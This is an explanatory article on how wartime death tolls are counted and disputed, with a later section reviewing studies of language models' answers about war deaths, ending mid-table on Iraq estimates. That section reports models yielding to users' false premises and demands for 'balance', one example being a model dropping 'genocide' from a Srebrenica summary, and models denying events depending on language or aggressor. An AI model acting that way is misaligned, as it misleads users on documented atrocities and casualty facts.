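# How language models should report disputed wartime death tolls

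## What a wartime death toll counts and how it is produced

A wartime death toll is a stated number of people killed in a war. Health ministries, armies, UN offices, charities and university researchers publish death tolls, often during the fighting, and for most wars the published numbers differ. People also ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how many people have died in a war, and they expect a number in reply.

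Several death tolls for the same war can be correct at once because they count different things. Suppose fighting kills 6,000 people, 4,000 of them civilians and 2,000 fighters. Another 3,000 people die because clinics have closed or the water is unsafe. A human rights group has recorded 3,500 of the deaths from fighting, 2,800 of them civilian. If a user asks for the war's death toll, "at least 2,800", "at least 3,500", "4,000", "6,000" and "9,000" are all defensible answers.

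In Ukraine, figures that count different things are easily mistaken for competing death tolls. In August 2026 a senior UN official, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council that at least 16,874 civilians had died since Russia invaded in February 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *ООН подтвердила гибель почти 17 тысяч мирных жителей Украины с начала войны* (2026). Five weeks later the Russian official Rodion Miroshnik put the civilian victims of Ukrainian forces at more than 34,500, in RIA Novosti's *Мирошник рассказал, сколько человек пострадали от атак ВСУ с 2022 года* (2026). The second number is about twice the first, but Miroshnik's word, *postradavshie*, means people harmed, including the wounded. The closest UN figure is 68,147 civilians killed or injured, but it covers harm done by both sides. Neither official's figure includes soldiers, so neither is an answer to the question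 in the first paragraph. Even for civilians alone, no reliable total exists, as The Moscow Times noted in *Ukraine civilian deaths in 2025 highest since 2022, UN says* (2026).

### Which deaths

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, is responsible for the UN's global statistic on conflict deaths, and its definitions are the nearest thing to a common standard. OHCHR's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) separates direct deaths from indirect ones. A direct, or violent, death comes from the fighting itself, such as from a shell, bullet or mine. OHCHR also counts some deaths without weapons as direct, such as when a party starves people on purpose or holds an ambulance at a checkpoint until the patient dies. An indirect death happens when someone dies because war has cut off food, medicine or clean water. The boundary depends partly on intent, which a doctor can't determine by examining a malnourished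 child.

Excess deaths are the deaths during a war minus the number expected had there been no war. Suppose 5 people in every 1,000 died each year before the war and 8 in every 1,000 die each year during it. In a country of a million, that makes 3,000 excess deaths a year. If the true peacetime rate was 6, the excess drops to 2,000, even though the wartime records haven't changed. An excess figure includes both violent and indirect deaths, so it will normally exceed a count of violent deaths for the same war without contradicting it. Studies rarely separate the two. *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries* (Mahgoub and Ferrario, 2025) reviewed 43 studies of indirect deaths, and only three of them reported indirect deaths separately.

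Death tolls may also classify the dead as civilians or combatants. *Civilian deaths in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2023) gives the working definition OHCHR used for Syria, which treats as a civilian anyone who, at the time of death, was neither a member of the state's armed forces nor taking a direct part in the fighting. Everyone else is a combatant, or fighter, in the loose sense used in death tolls. Many records don't have enough information to support either label, and the UN's statistic includes an "unknown" category.

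An identified death is one recorded with the victim's name. In its Syrian work, OHCHR also required a date and a province. An unidentified death is one that somebody has confirmed without learning who died, as often happens after a suicide bombing. OHCHR's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) recommends including unidentified deaths because the unnamed victims may be mostly women and children, in which case a list of names alone would misrepresent who was killed. In Syria, however, OHCHR excluded unidentified deaths because its analysts used names, including the father's name, to tell victims apart.

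A death toll should list missing people separately from the dead, because they may or may not have been killed. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered to receive aid. Two weeks later, the Ukrainian authorities announced 72 dead and four missing, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The four might have been under the rubble or might have escaped, so adding them to the 72 could overstate the toll, and leaving them out could understate it.

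The word "casualties" probably causes more confusion than any of these distinctions. OHCHR's Syria report uses it for deaths only, while the same office's monitoring mission in Ukraine also includes the injured. For 2025, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2026) verified 14,656 civilian casualties, of whom 2,514 were killed and 12,142 injured. A reader who applied the Syria report's definition to that total would overstate the death toll nearly sixfold.

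A death toll can also be either a documented count or an estimate. A documented count is a tally of individually recorded deaths. It omits every unrecorded death, so it should be reported with the words "at least". An estimate uses statistics to infer the number of all deaths, recorded or not, and has a stated uncertainty. The two can differ greatly. For the first ten years of Syria's war, OHCHR had records of 143,350 civilian deaths and estimated that there were 306,887.

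A projection applies an assumed ratio or trend to an older number, without measuring deaths. *Iraq War mortality estimates* (Tapp, Burkle and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 13 death tolls, including a projection by Just Foreign Policy, a group that campaigns to change US foreign policy. The group took a survey estimate for July 2006 and multiplied it by the growth since then in Iraq Body Count, a tally of deaths reported in the press. By January 2008 the result was 1,168,058. This method works only if the press kept reporting the same fraction of deaths throughout, and any error in the 2006 estimate carries over into the result. The group called its number rough, but giving all seven digits makes it look like a count.

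Researchers have not agreed on how to define these terms. None of the 69 studies in Mahgoub and Ferrario's review defined conflict-related deaths, and 26 of them did not specify whether they covered civilians, combatants or both. The UN's human rights chief is still urging recorders to develop "internationally agreed definitions", as Every Casualty Counts reports in *Impact of casualty recording on the promotion and protection of human rights*.

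### Hospitals and morgues

In peacetime, a state with a working bureaucracy knows how many people die because each death is recorded on a certificate. A good system of this kind is generally the best source of death data, according to *Estimating death rates in complex humanitarian emergencies using the network survival method*. In wartime, the health ministry uses whatever remains of the system. Hospital and morgue staff record what they can about each body that arrives, and the ministry adds up their reports to produce a documented count, often daily. Gaza's health ministry publishes the best-known current example.

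The count is quick and rests on actual bodies, but it includes only those that are brought in. Families bury their dead at home when the road is under fire, and some bodies stay under collapsed buildings for months. Mahgoub and Ferrario describe registration getting worse as a conflict goes on, with fighting destroying clinics and the records inside them. The count therefore tends to fail in the places and weeks where people are dying fastest, and a fall in recorded deaths may mean only that a hospital has closed. Some of these weaknesses also exist in peacetime, and war makes them worse. *Improving the measurement of adult mortality* lists low registration, slow processing and a shortage of certified causes of death as problems across many poorer countries.

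Morgue figures can also include deaths unrelated to the war. In the Baghdad figures that the UN used in 2006, about 5 or 6 per cent of the bodies were of people who had not died violently. Morgues also rarely have proof of whether a dead person was a fighter.

A health ministry also answers to a government, which is often a party to the war and can withhold the ministry's figures or extend them beyond the data. In early 2007, Iraq's government refused the UN mission there access to the ministry's overall mortality figures. In November 2006, the Iraqi health minister announced between 100,000 and 150,000 violent deaths since the invasion of March 2003. The figure was largely a projection, though it sounded like a hospital count. Ministry staff had only begun collecting data in 2004, and they applied recent rates of 75 to 100 deaths a day to the whole period since the invasion. Tapp and colleagues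 point out that this may overstate deaths in the early months, since the killing had grown worse by 2006.

### Casualty recording

In casualty recording, an official body or an NGO continuously lists individual deaths or deadly incidents. Recorders draw on a wider range of sources than a hospital does, including relatives, eyewitnesses, police files, videos, press reports and sometimes statements by the forces that carried out the attack. They produce a database of people or incidents, ideally with a place, date, cause and alleged perpetrator for each. The UN's longest-running system began in Afghanistan in 2007. NGOs' methods vary widely. Iraq Body Count, for example, used English-language online media, required two independent reports, and published a range where the reports disagreed.

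OHCHR has a stricter standard. For each piece of information, its recorders aim to find three independent and reliable sources that agree. A reliable primary source, such as a survivor or a post-mortem report, may need only one other source to support it, and that can be the recorder's own observation of, say, injuries consistent with the account. In exceptional cases, a single account may be enough if its details match what the recorder already knows about the incident and similar ones. Independence matters more than the number of sources, so five newspapers carrying the same agency story count as one source. OHCHR calls this problem circular reporting. Taken together, the sources must give "reasonable grounds to believe" that a given number of people died in a particular place, on a particular date, in connection with the conflict. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction,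 and meeting it does not establish whether the killing was unlawful.

This standard produces low numbers. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's monthly report for October 2026, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), shows why. The mission verified at least 372 civilian deaths that month, 12 of them in territory under Russian occupation. Public statements by Russian authorities about incidents in the same territory added up to at least 90 deaths, with at least 59 more inside Russia. The mission could not verify most of these claims because it has no access there and few independent sources.

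The mission has verified 12 of the 90 reported deaths. The other 78 are unverified, which does not mean they were invented. The mission applies the same test to the 72 deaths that the Ukrainian authorities reported at Komyshuvakha. In mid-November it was still checking who the dead were and whether they were civilians, but it had already confirmed that dozens of them were, because it can check on that side of the front line.

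Investigators' access affects the yearly figures too. Of the 2,514 civilian deaths that the mission verified for 2025, 2,395 were in territory held by the Ukrainian government. That imbalance must partly reflect where the missiles fell and partly where investigators could work, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing the two sides' verified deaths as a measure of relative suffering is therefore a mistake, even with figures this careful.

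Leaving out some kinds of deaths lowers the numbers further. Most UN recording covers only civilians, and in wars it has generally covered only deaths from weapons. The UN mission in Libya left out people whom their captors had executed or tortured to death. Confirming a death can take months, so earlier totals rise as confirmations come in. Recorders sometimes stop producing figures because they cannot get reliable information, as OHCHR did for Syria for several years.

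### Household surveys

Survey teams look for deaths by interviewing households, rather than waiting for reports as recorders do. They randomly pick neighbourhoods or villages, called clusters, and visit perhaps 10 to 40 households in each. They ask who has lived in the house, who has died, when and of what, and some ask to see a death certificate. Researchers calculate a death rate from the answers and apply it to the whole population. The resulting estimate includes deaths that never reached a hospital or a newspaper, and it can include indirect deaths if the interviewers ask about every cause.

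The weak point of a survey is its sample, because violence is often concentrated in some places and a survey visits only a few dozen or a few hundred. In a country of a million people, a survey of ten clusters of 100 people each covers one person in 1,000, so each reported death stands for 1,000. If the killing has fallen fairly evenly, five clusters might report one death each and the other five might report three each, for a total of 20 deaths and an estimate of 20,000. If instead nine clusters report one death each and the tenth, in a shelled town, reports eleven, the total and the estimate are the same.

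A different draw of clusters would change the estimate much more in the lumpy case than in the even one. In the even case, swapping one cluster for another moves the estimate by at most 2,000. In the lumpy case, a draw that missed the shelled town would give 10,000, and a draw that hit two such towns would give 30,000. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range built so that about 95 in 100 repeats of the survey would produce a range containing the true number. The margin on each side is roughly 2 × √n × s sampled deaths, where n is the number of clusters and s is the standard deviation of deaths between them. Here s is about 1.05 in the even case and 3.16 in the lumpy one, which gives intervals of about 13,000 to 27,000 and 0 to 40,000.

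In a 2004 survey of Iraq, one of the 33 clusters was in Falluja, where the fighting had been fierce. Including that cluster, the estimated death rate since the invasion was 12.3 per 1,000 people a year, with an interval from 1.4 to 23.2. Without it, the estimate was 7.9, with an interval from 5.6 to 10.2. Leaving out Falluja narrows the interval, but it also omits deaths that really happened. Researchers still learn something from a wide interval, and values near its middle are more likely than values near its ends.

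Household surveys miss families in which everyone died, and a bigger sample doesn't fix this. If ten people die in a sample of 200 households, interviewers will hear about all ten if they came from different families, but about none if they were two families of five who died together, because the interviewers will find a ruin or a locked door and go on to the next house. Surveys also miss families who fled abroad after a death. Both omissions always make the estimate too low, especially where single strikes kill whole families. Asking people about their brothers and sisters instead of their own household partly corrects this, since a sister in another town can report a family that no longer exists.

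Memory and fear also distort survey answers. When interviewers returned to some homes after another 2004 survey in Iraq, they heard of more deaths among small children than on the first visit. Interviewers also usually cannot enter the most dangerous districts.

Two surveys can disagree without either being wrong. In Darfur in 2004, a survey backed by the World Health Organization found death rates above the emergency threshold, while one by the World Food Programme found them below it. Both used the same sampling method, but the first covered only displaced people and asked about June to August, while the second also covered residents who had stayed and asked about February to September. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (Colombo and Altare, 2025) attributes the contradiction mainly to those two differences. Estimates for Iraq varied far more, from 48 deaths a day to 759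 across all the methods in Tapp and colleagues' review.

### Capture-recapture

The fourth method uses existing lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. Biologists developed it to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see how many of the second catch have marks. With war deaths, being on a list takes the place of the mark.

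Say a doctors' group has a list of 600 names and a human rights group has a list of 500. Matching the lists turns up 200 people who are on both. So the second list caught 200 of the 600 people on the first, or one in three. If it caught one in three of all the dead, then its 500 names are a third of the total, and the total is 1,500. As a formula:

N = 600 × 500 / 200 = 1,500

The two lists together hold 900 different people (600 + 500 − 200), which leaves 600 dead who are on neither.

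This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. In practice, the groups may read the same social media pages, or both may hear of deaths in the capital and miss those in the villages. If shared sources push the overlap up to 300 names, the estimate becomes N = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. That is a third lower than before, although only the way the two groups found their names has changed. The estimate can just as easily be too high.

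| Names on both lists | Estimated total | On neither list | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 200 | The groups share sources |
| 200 | 1,500 | 600 | The lists are independent |
| 150 | 2,000 | 1,050 | Clerks miss 50 true matches, for instance through variant spellings |
| 100 | 3,000 | 2,000 | Each group works mainly in its own territory |

A third list helps because the overlaps among three lists give some evidence of which pairs depend on each other. In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues (2019) used three civil society lists of protesters killed in Sudan from December 2018, a small case of repression rather than war. Up to the end of February 2019, the lists held 69 different people. The researchers fitted eight models, each with a different assumption about which lists depended on which. The models'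 estimates of the number of deaths missing from every list ranged from 1 to 16. Averaging the models by how well each was supported gave 6, with an interval from 2 to 31. By 9 April the lists held 104 names and the estimated total was about 117. The researchers cite a government figure of 29.

Adding more lists cannot account for people whom no list could have reached. Dahab and colleagues concede that deaths in small towns and outlying regions may have escaped all three lists. Matching records across lists was easy with about a hundred names, but it is a serious statistical problem with the hundreds of thousands of records from Syria. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, a later study that built its lists by asking local informants, reports problems with vague area boundaries, uncertain matches and informants under-reporting the deaths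 of children.

### What the parties dispute

Warring parties dispute death tolls because the tolls affect who gets blamed. A high toll can bring in aid, sympathy and war crimes investigators, and a low one can help keep an ally's support. OHCHR warns in its metadata that both sides in a war may have reasons to inflate or deflate the count. Which they prefer depends on whose deaths are being counted. For example, a government may want to publicize how many of its civilians the enemy has killed but not how many of its soldiers have died.

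Disputes over death tolls usually appear to be about the total. For the 2013 protests in Sudan, the government reported 85 deaths, and civil society groups reported between 170 and 230. Such a gap may come from concealment, different definitions or different access, and readers can't tell which from the totals alone.

Disputes over a single incident are easier to resolve, since there is one place to inspect and a limited number of dead. But first figures are least reliable for these incidents, because officials announce a number within hours or days and investigators need weeks. The parties tend to argue over whose weapon caused the deaths and what the target was, as well as how many died.

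The civilian share is harder to settle than either. A name, a date and a place can prove a death without showing whether the person was a fighter. Of the 350,209 identified deaths in OHCHR's Syrian records, sources contradicted one another about civilian status in 44,768 cases and gave no status in another 23,116. Civilians make up 41 per cent of the dead if none of those people are counted as civilians, and 60 per cent if all of them are. Two parties could therefore accept every name on the list and still disagree about whether most of the dead were civilians. Recorders often need a working presumption, for instance that people killed by a bomb in a market are civilians unless there is evidence otherwise, and a party that rejects the presumption will reject the share.

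Disputes about cause mostly concern deaths from hunger and disease. Colombo and Altare note that governments resist official declarations of famine, as in Tigray in 2021, because a declaration brands them as unable to feed their people or as starving them on purpose. The sides can agree that a child died but disagree about why. One may attribute the death to drought or poverty, another to the war in general, and a third to a commander who stopped the food trucks. Under OHCHR's definition, the third explanation would make it a direct death.

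## What language models have been found to say about war deaths

Only one published study seems to have tested language models' figures for war deaths on a large scale, and it used models that are now several generations old. Later researchers have instead tested models' opinions about the war in Ukraine, legal judgments on imaginary wars, and answers to factual questions about the news. Their results give a fairly good idea of how a model gets a death toll wrong, but not of how often current models do.

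### The airstrike study

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2025, preprint 2023), Steinert and Kazenwadel tested whether ChatGPT's answer depends on the language of the question. They randomly picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event dataset, which draws largely on international news reports. For each strike, they wrote a short question asking how many people died and giving the attacker, place and date, for example the Turkish airstrike on Midyat on 8 August 2015.

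The researchers then used a script to ask GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, each question 50 times in each language, because its answers vary by chance between runs. The questions about the Israeli strikes were in Hebrew and Arabic, and those about the Turkish strikes were in Turkish and Kurdish. GPT-3.5 also did the translation, and native speakers checked a sample. The researchers told the model that it was an expert in quantitative military history, because more ordinary instructions produced too many answers without exact numbers. Everyday users may therefore have received vaguer answers than the researchers did.

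On average, the death tolls were 34 ± 11 per cent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 ± 12 per cent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The researchers divided each gap by the midpoint of the two figures, so a 34 per cent gap could mean 117 deaths in Arabic and 83 in Hebrew, which is about 29 per cent lower. The ± values are standard errors, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Hebrew–Arabic gap is roughly 12 to 56 per cent. In both pairs, the death toll was lower in the attacker's language, even though Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has far more than Kurdish, so the amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern.

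Sometimes GPT-3.5 denied that a strike had happened or described a different event. The researchers left these evasive answers out of the averages. They report 50 such answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Counting them as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50 per cent. When asked in Turkish about deaths that Turkey had caused, the model often replied that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This looks like a garbled version of an event from February 2021, when Turkey said that the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had executed 13 captives in Iraq.

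It would be easy to assume that the Arabic answers were right and the Hebrew ones hid deaths. The researchers' own check suggests otherwise. They searched a news database for Arabic reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after, matched the reports to the strikes by details such as the victims' identities, and threw out running totals. The Arabic press agreed with the Uppsala dataset, and GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages. The Hebrew answers were less inflated. (The dataset also relies on the press, so this comparison can't reveal deaths that journalists missed.)

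Steinert and Kazenwadel think that the model never learned to connect each strike with its own death toll. Words such as "airstrike", "Gaza" and "killed" appear together most often in reports of the deadliest attacks and in running totals, so the model tends to produce those numbers instead. Arabic text has many such reports. The researchers found a Turkish-language news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and it gave one death, while the dataset lists five. With so little text to learn from, the model denies the strike or changes the subject. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not examine the training data and the news database had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources.

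They repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher figures in the language of the people under attack and more evasive answers in the attacker's language. It evaded less often than GPT-3.5 but also gave fewer exact numbers. Twenty strikes are too few to tell whether the gap between languages had shrunk. All the strikes were by states with air forces. If the explanation is right, questions about Palestinian rocket attacks on Israel should produce higher death tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic, but the study did not include such attacks.

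### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on a current model. The closest recent work measures opinions. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, with one statement in each pair leaning towards each side. One pair, for example, blames the war on either NATO's expansion or Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated each of the 20 statements ten times in 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings. Chupilkin then subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 to 100.

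The balance favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −44.97 in Russian and −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages produced more Russia-leaning answers also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid (−0.71 across 41 donors).

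Language therefore still affects what models say about a war, but this doesn't show that the death tolls they give differ. A model may judge sanctions differently in Russian and Ukrainian and still give the same number of civilian deaths in both. For languages with little text online, such as Sango, a score nearer zero might mean only that the model understands the statements less well.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, varied the countries and kept the language, English, constant. They wrote 61 hypothetical violations of international law, set in the future, and made two versions of each prompt, with the aggressor and target swapped. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered 5,600 of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five scales. The severity scale covers hedging.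 If the violation is stated as fact in one answer but hedged in the other, the pair gets 2 points, for a moderate inconsistency.

Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so the researchers also tested fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany as controls. Countries in tension or at war scored higher than the controls in all seven models, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B) out of 15. The severity scale accounted for 0.24 points of the increase on average. Uneven hedging may explain some of that, but the scale also covers how grave the answers make the harm sound. The hedges were about legal conclusions, so they are weak evidence of how a model would word a number.

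Qwen3.5-122B also denied events one-sidedly. In 22.3 per cent of the pairs involving tension or war, it rejected the scenario when one country was the aggressor, for instance by calling the events factually wrong, but accepted it when the other country was. GPT-3.5's denials depended instead on the language of the question.

### Chatbots with web search

Chatbots now commonly search the web when someone asks about the news, so tests with search switched on better reflect what users see. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised a large test of this kind in mid-2025 and reported the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded answers by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of 2,709 answers to a standard set of 30 questions, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem.

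One of the 30 questions asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, which had struck about two months earlier. Leaving aside faulty sourcing, the EBU found significant problems in 47 per cent of the answers, the second-highest share for any question, compared with 9 per cent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU attributes the problems to chatbots' difficulty with stories whose facts keep changing. Death tolls in wars also keep changing, and some parties have reasons to dispute them.

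Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, got better results from newer systems. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots chose from five options and were right 88 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 95.6 per cent. The chatbots did nearly as well in Arabic and Turkish as in English, but about ten points worse in Hindi. The researchers also asked one day's questions without options, which is how someone would ask for a death toll, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

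These scores cover all kinds of news, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the detail in the BBC story. That is reasonable for a settled fact, such as which city hosted a peace conference. But if a death toll is disputed, a chatbot could get full marks by repeating the BBC's figure without mentioning that others exist.

### Different sources in different languages

A model's reported death toll can vary with the language of the question only if its training text differs between languages. Newspapers in the attacker's language may print few death figures for their own side's strikes, so a model trained on them would learn few and give lower or evasive answers in that language. This explanation is plausible but unproven, although the effect of language on GPT-3.5's answers is well established. Chupilkin cites research that found Chinese state media in training datasets and shifted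 a model's answers by training it further on such material.

Web search changes the sources chatbots use, but those sources are still not equal. Suzgun and colleagues found that English Wikipedia was among the three most-cited sites for questions in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. If the same happens with questions about war deaths, people who ask in the languages of opposing sides may start to receive the same English-language figure. That would narrow the gap between their answers, but the shared figure could still be wrong. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, chatbots found English pages that put it at 10 to 12 per cent, while the BBC's Hindi story reported 7 per cent. The study did not test Hebrew or Kurdish, so it is unknown whether search closes the gap that Steinert and Kazenwadel found.

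### Death tolls that go out of date

A war can continue after a model's training data ends. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, more than 16 months before Suzgun and colleagues tested it. If a documented count rises by 30 deaths a day, a model answering from memory after that long will be about 15,000 deaths short. The shortfall may be even larger, because an older total has had more time to spread across the web and may appear in the training data more often than the latest one.

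Researchers have shown this problem clearly for news in general, and search fixes most of it. On Suzgun and colleagues' questions about the US and Canada, chatbots were right 51 to 61 per cent of the time without search and 89 to 97 per cent with it. The remaining problem is that search returns old pages along with new ones. Hu, Singh and colleagues studied this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), using 144 questions about changing facts, none chosen for being about war. They gave GPT-5.4-mini a fixed set of pages for each question and varied the misleading ones, keeping their number and length about the same.

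| Pages given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only pages that support the right answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With old claims under new dates and invented claims as well | 43.1% |
| The same mixture, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Clearly outdated pages did little harm, probably because a model can often just pick the newest page. That doesn't work when an old claim appears under a new date. This happens all the time in war reporting, where an article from this morning may quote a death toll from last month.

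### One outlet's number

Search can also introduce errors, because the chatbot takes a figure from one of the pages its search tool ranks highly and presents it as the answer. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked how many of the nine dead were children. The BBC reported six. GPT-5 gave the number as five in a one-sentence answer that cited only the website of *People* magazine and did not mention that other outlets had a different number.

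The news outlets cited in an answer depend partly on the chatbot. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. The BBC's restrictions on automated access may explain this difference more than search quality does. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera.

News outlets covering a war differ in which party's figures they print and how much doubt they attach to them. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) found that the BBC used wording that cast doubt on the source in 1 to 2 per cent of its statements with casualty figures in earlier Gaza wars, and in about 20 per cent in the war that began in 2023. A chatbot that relied on the BBC could repeat its caveats along with its numbers. Relying on a single outlet is a demonstrated problem in chatbots' answers about news, but nobody has measured how often it determines the death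 toll they give for a war.

### Figures with different scopes

*Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a model that answered that between 150,000 and 500,000 people had died at the Nazi extermination camp at Chelmno. One of the model's source passages estimated that 450,000 to 500,000 people "were actually there" and that 150,000 to 300,000 died. The top of the model's range was therefore an estimate of people at the camp, not of deaths. A model could make a similar mistake about civilian deaths in Ukraine if a search returned the UN's 16,874 killed next to its 68,147 killed or injured, and the model combined them into a range.

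Claude 4.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake in Suzgun and colleagues' test. While looking for the budget of a Canadian television series, it found several sources that put it below 5 million Canadian dollars an episode and one that gave about $3.6 million. It chose 3.6 million Canadian dollars, on the grounds that this was the most specific figure, but the 3.6 million was almost certainly the same budget in US dollars. Preferring the most exact number would be a bad rule for death tolls too, because among the figures for Iraq it would mean favouring Just Foreign Policy's projection of 1,168,058.

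This mechanism has produced at least one wrong death toll, and it probably also explains why GPT-3.5, by Steinert and Kazenwadel's account, mixed up the tolls of single strikes with running totals. Search doesn't prevent the error and can give a model more figures to confuse. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by nine points more than outdated pages alone did. Having a model first judge whether each page was relevant and reliable raised accuracy from 43.1 to 57.6 per cent when pages contained invented claims. It did not help with the natural mixture of outdated and off-target pages, where accuracy went from 55.6 to 52.8 per cent.

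Researchers disagree about which step of a search causes most errors. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5 per cent of them to finding the wrong page or no useful page, and say that models nearly always extract the right answer from the right source. Hu and colleagues find that leading models more often go wrong after retrieving everything they need. Part of the disagreement is probably about how to label errors. Nearly a third of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' test came from using a page on the same topic with different details, which Hu and colleagues would call distraction if the right page had also been in the results. The two teams also used different questions. One asked about details of local news, while the other used many puzzles that had been refined until leading models failed. For famous wars, Hu and colleagues' diagnosis seems more relevant, because the competing death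 tolls are easy to find and hard to tell apart.

### Following the user's framing

Users often include a claim in their questions. Someone may ask how many of the 200 people killed in a strike were fighters, when the only documented count is 20. A chatbot that accepts the premise will look for a breakdown of 200 deaths and may make one up.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this by slipping a false detail into questions about real news, in English and with search on. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88 per cent to 19 per cent, close to chance, and it accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time. Grok 4 was the most accurate, at 70 per cent. It detected only 59 per cent of the false premises but often found the right facts anyway, so good retrieval evidently helps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 per cent but answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly.

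Some models also give way when users demand "balance" about atrocities that courts or solid documentation have already established. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations in 90 three-turn conversations each, based on real conflicts. Five of the nine failed 80 to 100 per cent of the conversations in which the user made this demand. Grok 4, for example, agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica and to present the legal finding as one perspective among several. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed only 7 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge. These percentages are based on only about 15 conversations per model. Kryshtal suggests that models give way because they are trained to be helpful, but this is still a hypothesis.

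Yielding to the user is therefore well documented for news facts and descriptions of atrocities, and web search does not prevent it. Neither test measured whether a user can get a model to give a different death toll.

Telling the model who is asking seems to have a weaker effect than telling it something false. When Abboud and colleagues added the user's nationality to their prompts, the answers often changed, but the net shift towards the user's country was small and statistically significant in only one of seven models. Models may differ a good deal in how much their answers depend on the user. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) scored how consistently models give the same facts to users from different demographic groups, and the scores varied most on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, from 0.49 to 0.92. The lowest-scoring model had returned several empty or invalid answers, so its score partly reflects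 a failure to answer.

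## Iraq: which of the conflicting estimates held up

A chatbot that searches for the number of people killed in the Iraq war will find figures from tens of thousands to more than a million. Most of them cover violent deaths after the US-led invasion of March 2003, so different definitions explain only part of the gap. Some of the figures are wrong, and researchers now have a fairly good idea which ones.

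### Seven death tolls

Of the seven death tolls that start from the invasion, only Iraq Body Count's is a documented count. Tapp and colleagues describe the project as largely a response by activists to the US refusal to count Iraqi dead, so its founders had no obvious motive to understate the toll.

The other six are surveys. The largest, the UN Development Programme's 2004 Iraq Living Conditions Survey, covered war deaths along with many other subjects. The medical journal *The Lancet* published the next two, both by teams based mainly at Johns Hopkins University. *Mortality before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Roberts, Lafta and colleagues, 2004) used the sample with the Falluja cluster that made the interval so wide. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) used a somewhat larger sample, in which families reported 300 violent deaths since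 the invasion, so each reported death represented about 2,000 in the country.

The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group (2008), in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, reported on five times as many households, which Iraqi ministries had surveyed with the World Health Organization. In September 2007, Opinion Research Business (ORB), a British polling firm, estimated that 1.2 million people had been killed. It lowered the estimate to just over a million four months later, after more interviews in the countryside. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, asked Iraqis in 2011 about deaths in their households and, separately, about those of their siblings.

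| Source | Households (clusters) | March 2003 to | Published figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | none | June 2006 | 47,668 violent deaths, civilians only | none |
| Living Conditions Survey | 21,668 (2,200) | May 2004 | 24,000 war-related deaths | 18,000–29,000 |
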